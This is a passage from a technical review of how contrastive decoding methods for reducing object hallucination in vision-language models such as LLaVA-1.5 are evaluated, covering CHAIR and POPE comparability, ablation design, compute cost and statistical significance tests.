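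No visual study in the table tuned the temperature of plain sampling, so none shows how much of a contrastive method's gain could come from lowering the temperature. None of them ran all four combinations of contrast and cut-off on captions either. Bendre and colleagues did not test contrast alone, and Huo and colleagues did not test the cut-off alone. Caption scores from different papers are rarely comparable, so one paper's number usually can't fill the gap in the other.

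### Why caption scores don't carry over between papers

LLaVA-1.5 7B had a CHAIR-S of 50.0% with greedy decoding in Bendre and colleagues' tests. Yin and colleagues report 21.6% for greedy decoding but don't name the model. Judging by other results for LLaVA-1.5, the length limit probably explains most of the gap.

| Study | Decoding | Limit in tokens | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* | Greedy | 64 | 21.3% | 6.6% |
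| *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* | Greedy | 128 | 46.9% | 13.3% |
| *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* | Greedy | 256 | 47.9% | 13.6% |
| Wan and colleagues | Direct sampling | 64 | 26.2% | 9.4% |
| Wan and colleagues | Direct sampling | 128 | 55.0% | 16.3% |
| Fazli and colleagues | Greedy | 512 | 46.6% | 14.8% |
| *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* | Greedy | 512 | 50.9% | 15.4% |
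| Bendre and colleagues | Greedy | 1,024 | 50.0% | 13.9% |

Raising the limit from 64 to 128 tokens more than doubled CHAIR-S, but raising it from 128 to 256 added only one point. LLaVA-1.5's captions averaged 88 tokens in Fazli and colleagues' tests, so a limit of 64 cuts off many captions before their final sentences, where errors are most common. Yin and colleagues' CHAIR-I of 7.2% also fits a limit of about 64 tokens, though a different model could have produced the same scores.

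The prompts explain little of this gap. Bendre and colleagues used "Describe this image in detail." and Fazli and colleagues used the same sentence with "Please" in front. The choice of images explains much of the remaining variation. The table's greedy scores for token limits of 256 or more, together with the 53.8% in *Revisit What You See*, have a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Drawing different random sets of 500 images would produce a standard deviation of about 2.2 points by chance.

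The token limit can also change which method looks better. In Wan and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5, M3ID had a lower CHAIR-S than direct sampling at 64 tokens (21.4% against 26.2%) but a higher one at 128 tokens (56.6% against 55.0%). The same reversal occurred with VCD on InstructBLIP, which was 1.2 points below direct sampling at 64 tokens and 3.4 points above it at 128.

Some papers appear to reuse old scores. *Test-Time Hallucination Control in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives VCD a CHAIR-S of 20.30% on LLaVA-1.5, with a spread of 1.10, and *Beyond Global Editing* (2026) reports the same figures. The two papers' VCD scores and spreads also match exactly on two other models and on two other measures. Independent runs would be very unlikely to match this closely, so at least one paper probably took its scores from elsewhere. Bendre and colleagues measured 57.2% for VCD with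 sampling, so a new method tested with their settings would look very poor next to the 20.30%.

Baseline scores can differ even between versions of the same paper. Bendre and colleagues report a greedy CHAIR-S of 30.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in one version and 22.8% in another, presumably because they changed the code or the settings. The safest practice is to rerun every baseline with the same images, prompt, length limit, number format and scoring program as the new method.

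POPE has a similar problem, because small differences in the prompt change how often a model answers "yes". LLaVA-1.5 7B answered "yes" to 42.6% of the adversarial MSCOCO questions under greedy decoding in Yin and colleagues' tests, and to about 60% in *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts*. Making the model answer "yes" more often could raise accuracy in the first set-up and lower it in the second.

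### The set of runs

A matched comparison of a contrastive method needs eight kinds of run:

1. Greedy decoding without contrast.
2. Direct sampling.
3. Sampling at a tuned temperature, with and without the cut-off.
4. Cut-off-only sampling, with the same beta as the full method.
5. Sampling with contrast but no cut-off.
6. The full method with sampling.
7. The full method with greedy decoding.
8. A shift of the same size that contains no information about the image, with each decoding rule.

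There are two useful ways to tune the temperature, and they may give very different values. The first is to choose the value that scores best on held-out data, which shows whether a user could get the same benefit without a second pass. The second is to choose the value that gives the same average entropy as the full method. Sampling is then as random as the full method, so any remaining difference must come from how the contrast reorders the tokens.

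The last control depends on the task. For yes/no questions, it can be a constant added to the lead of "yes" over "no", chosen so that the control and the method have the same false-yes rate. For captions, it can be noise drawn separately for each token, with the same average and spread as the real adjustment.

The next table shows what each comparison isolates, with Bendre and colleagues' CHAIR-S scores for VCD on LLaVA-1.5 7B where they ran both sides.

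| From | To | What the difference measures | CHAIR-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Greedy | All the randomness of sampling | 57.4% → 50.0% |
| Direct sampling | Tuned temperature | Less randomness, same ranking of tokens | – |
| Direct sampling | Cut-off only | Removal of improbable tokens | 57.4% → 53.4% |
| Direct sampling | Contrast without cut-off | Contrast, including any absurd tokens it promotes | – |
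| Cut-off only | Full method, sampled | Contrast, including any fall in effective temperature | 53.4% → 57.2% |
| Cut-off at matched entropy | Full method, sampled | Reordering of the tokens that pass | – |
| Greedy | Full method, greedy | Changes in the top-ranked token | 50.0% → 55.0% |
| Same-size noise | Full method | Information in the contrast pass | 51.4% → 57.2% |

Sampling with full VCD scored almost the same on CHAIR-S as direct sampling (57.2% and 57.4%). The intermediate run, which used only the cut-off, suggests that this is because the cut-off lowered CHAIR-S by 4.0 points and the contrast raised it by 3.8. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, full VCD lowered CHAIR-S from 31.2% to 28.8%, but the cut-off alone lowered it to 23.5%, so adding the contrast made the captions worse. A paper that compared only direct sampling and full VCD would have credited the contrast with a 2.4-point improvement.

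These effects aren't always additive, because the benefit of the cut-off depends on how the contrast has changed the scores of improbable tokens. To measure this, researchers can subtract the contrast's effect without the cut-off from its effect with the cut-off. This requires running direct sampling, cut-off-only sampling, contrast without the cut-off and the full method on the same images.

### What to report with the scores

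For yes/no questions, accuracy needs the yes rate, recall and false-yes rate beside it. Many papers give only accuracy and F1, but on a balanced benchmark these are enough to recover the rest:

recall = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (1 − F1)

*Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* treats Fox's F1 scores as evidence that the method doesn't simply avoid saying "yes". On the adversarial questions with greedy decoding, Fox's accuracy of 82.43% and F1 of 82.64% imply a recall of about 84%, down from 89% without Fox. F1 still rose because false "yes" answers fell by more than correct ones.

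Caption comparisons need to report recall and average length. Methods given the same length limit can still produce captions of very different lengths. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) regenerated all captions at limits of 64, 80 and 128 tokens to control for length. But in its main test, a small trained add-on had already cut the average length from 61.1 to 27.6 and CHAIR-S from 37.0% to 26.5%, and a 64-token limit would hardly affect captions that short. A second method, which changed only how the model attends to the image, lowered CHAIR-S to 31.0% with an average length of 62.1, so shorter captions can't explain its gain.

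Sampled runs need several seeds. Anand and colleagues averaged three runs, while *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* averaged ten and tested significance with a t-test. Averaging over seeds reduces the randomness from sampling, but not the uncertainty about whether the result would hold on other images. Ten captions for each of 500 images are therefore much less informative than one caption for each of 5,000.

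Each method should also get the same number of settings to try, on data that isn't in the final test. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* partly did this, choosing three of Fox's settings for each model on a separate validation set, but it chose the strength of the second pass using accuracy on POPE itself. Values from 1 to 3 gave average accuracies between 85.3% and 86.0%, so that choice made little difference here.

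### The cost of the second pass

A contrastive method that doubles the computation should beat whatever else that computation could buy. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* timed several methods on LLaVA-1.5.

| Method | First token | Ten tokens | Each further token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 110 ms | 437 ms | 36 ms |
| VCD | 204 ms | 893 ms | 77 ms |
| SID | 202 ms | 890 ms | 76 ms |
| Fox | 206 ms | 1,040 ms | 93 ms |

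The last column is the difference between the first two, divided by nine. VCD took about twice as long as sampling throughout. SID was no faster than VCD, although its contrast pass handles fewer image tokens. Fox took about as long as VCD on the first token but about 2.6 times as long as sampling on each later one, which matters more for a caption than for a yes/no answer.

A larger model can serve as an equal-compute baseline. Running a 13-billion-parameter model once takes roughly as much computation as running a 7-billion-parameter model twice, though it needs more memory. In Yin and colleagues' greedy tests, LLaVA-1.5 13B without contrast averaged 85.7% on POPE, compared with 83.3% for the 7B model with VCD. The two setups are closer in Anand and colleagues' caption results, which use top-p sampling.

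| LLaVA-1.5 | CHAIR-S | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, no contrast | 50.2% | 76.4% |
| 7B with VCD | 53.3% | 77.9% |
| 7B with ICD | 52.5% | 77.7% |
| 7B with SID | 48.9% | 77.9% |

With SID, the smaller model did slightly better than the larger model on both measures, while with VCD and ICD it hallucinated more but named more real objects. A user who can't fit the larger model in memory could instead use the extra computation for beam search with two candidates.

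### How large a gain must be

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited set of questions. If a share p of n independent answers is correct, its standard error is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error is 0.65 points for 3,000 POPE questions at 85% accuracy and 2.2 points for 500 captions at a CHAIR-S of 50%. The difference between two separately tested methods has a standard error about 1.4 times as large, or 0.9 points on POPE and 3.2 points on captions, because both errors contribute. A difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds about two standard errors, which is 1.8 points on POPE and 6.2 points on captions.

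Decoding methods nearly always run on the same questions, which allows a more sensitive paired test. Questions that both methods answer correctly, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the answers that one method fixed or broke:

z = (fixed − broken) / √(fixed + broken)

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. On CONCOR's 2,000 questions, Chen and colleagues found that VCD fixed 62 wrong answers and broke 100 right ones, so accuracy fell by 1.9 points. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a standard error of 1.4 points, and the loss looks like it could be chance. The paired test gives a z of −38 / √162, or −3.0, which would happen by chance about three times in a thousand. Readers can't run the paired test if researchers publish only the two accuracies.

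McNemar's test also works for captions if we count the images on which only one method hallucinated. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* used a related test, the sign-flip permutation test. It takes the difference between two methods' scores on each image, flips the sign of each difference at random, and averages the results. This is repeated 10,000 times, and the p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as extreme as the average with the original signs. Unlike McNemar's test, it also works for scores that aren't simply right or wrong.

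Both tests assume that the cases are independent, but POPE has six questions about each image. Its three versions also repeat the questions about present objects, so the 9,000 MSCOCO questions include only about 1,500 distinct questions about present objects. For a model with 77% recall and a false-yes rate of 6%, counting each repeated question once raises the standard error of overall accuracy from 0.37 to about 0.57 points. Bendre and colleagues handled the grouping with a bootstrap that resamples each image together with all its questions.

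The table gives the smallest significant difference, and the true difference a test would detect 80% of the time. The paired rows assume that the methods disagree on 8% of POPE answers, as VCD and the baseline did on CONCOR, and on the status of 30% of captions.

| Test | Standard error of the difference | Significant from | Detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 POPE questions, unpaired | 0.9 points | 1.8 points | 2.6 points |
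| 3,000 POPE questions, paired | 0.5 points | 1.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 500 captions, unpaired | 3.2 points | 6.2 points | 8.9 points |
| 500 captions, paired | 2.4 points | 4.8 points | 6.9 points |

Many published gains are smaller than this. With greedy decoding, Fox raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the random POPE questions, 1.1 on the popular ones and 3.3 on the adversarial ones. The first gain is three questions out of 3,000, the second is of borderline significance even with pairing, and the third is clearly larger than chance would explain. Fox's 8.3-point reduction in CHAIR-S is also significant, assuming 500 captions. Wan and colleagues' figures for VCD on LLaVA-1.5 at 128 tokens, 54.4% against 55.0%, would differ by three captions in 500.

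*Beyond Logits* (2026) calls the gains from its attention-based contrast "notably robust" because they persist under greedy decoding, where the method lowered a CHAIR score by 1.2 points and raised recall by 1.8. If that score is CHAIR-S on 500 captions, six fewer captions contained a hallucinated object. The higher recall makes it unlikely that the score fell only because the captions mentioned fewer objects.

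The size of the test can be worked out in advance. For a paired test with an 80% chance of success,

n = 7.8 × share of cases on which the methods disagree / gain²

A paired test needs about 6,300 questions to detect a one-point gain on POPE if the two methods disagree on 8% of them, and about 2,600 captions to detect a three-point fall in CHAIR-S if they disagree on 30%. Unpaired tests would need about 20,000 questions and 4,400 captions. MSCOCO's validation set has some 40,000 images, so researchers could test on far more than the customary 500.

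Combining several small studies can also show a significant effect when no single study does. The three increases in CHAIR-S from adding VCD to greedy decoding average 4.2 points. If each study used a separate set of 500 images, the standard error of that average is about 1.7 points, which makes the average increase significant. Averaging differences is safer than comparing raw scores across studies, because both runs in each study used the same set-up. The average can still mislead if the effect changes with the length limit, as M3ID's did.

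A failure to find a difference needs the same scrutiny. Bendre and colleagues found that noise matched to SID's adjustments gave a CHAIR-S of 51.5%, compared with 51.8% for SID itself, and concluded that the contrast carries no signal specific to hallucination. With 500 captions and an unpaired test, the margin of error on that 0.3-point difference is about plus or minus six points, so SID could still be several points better or worse than noise.
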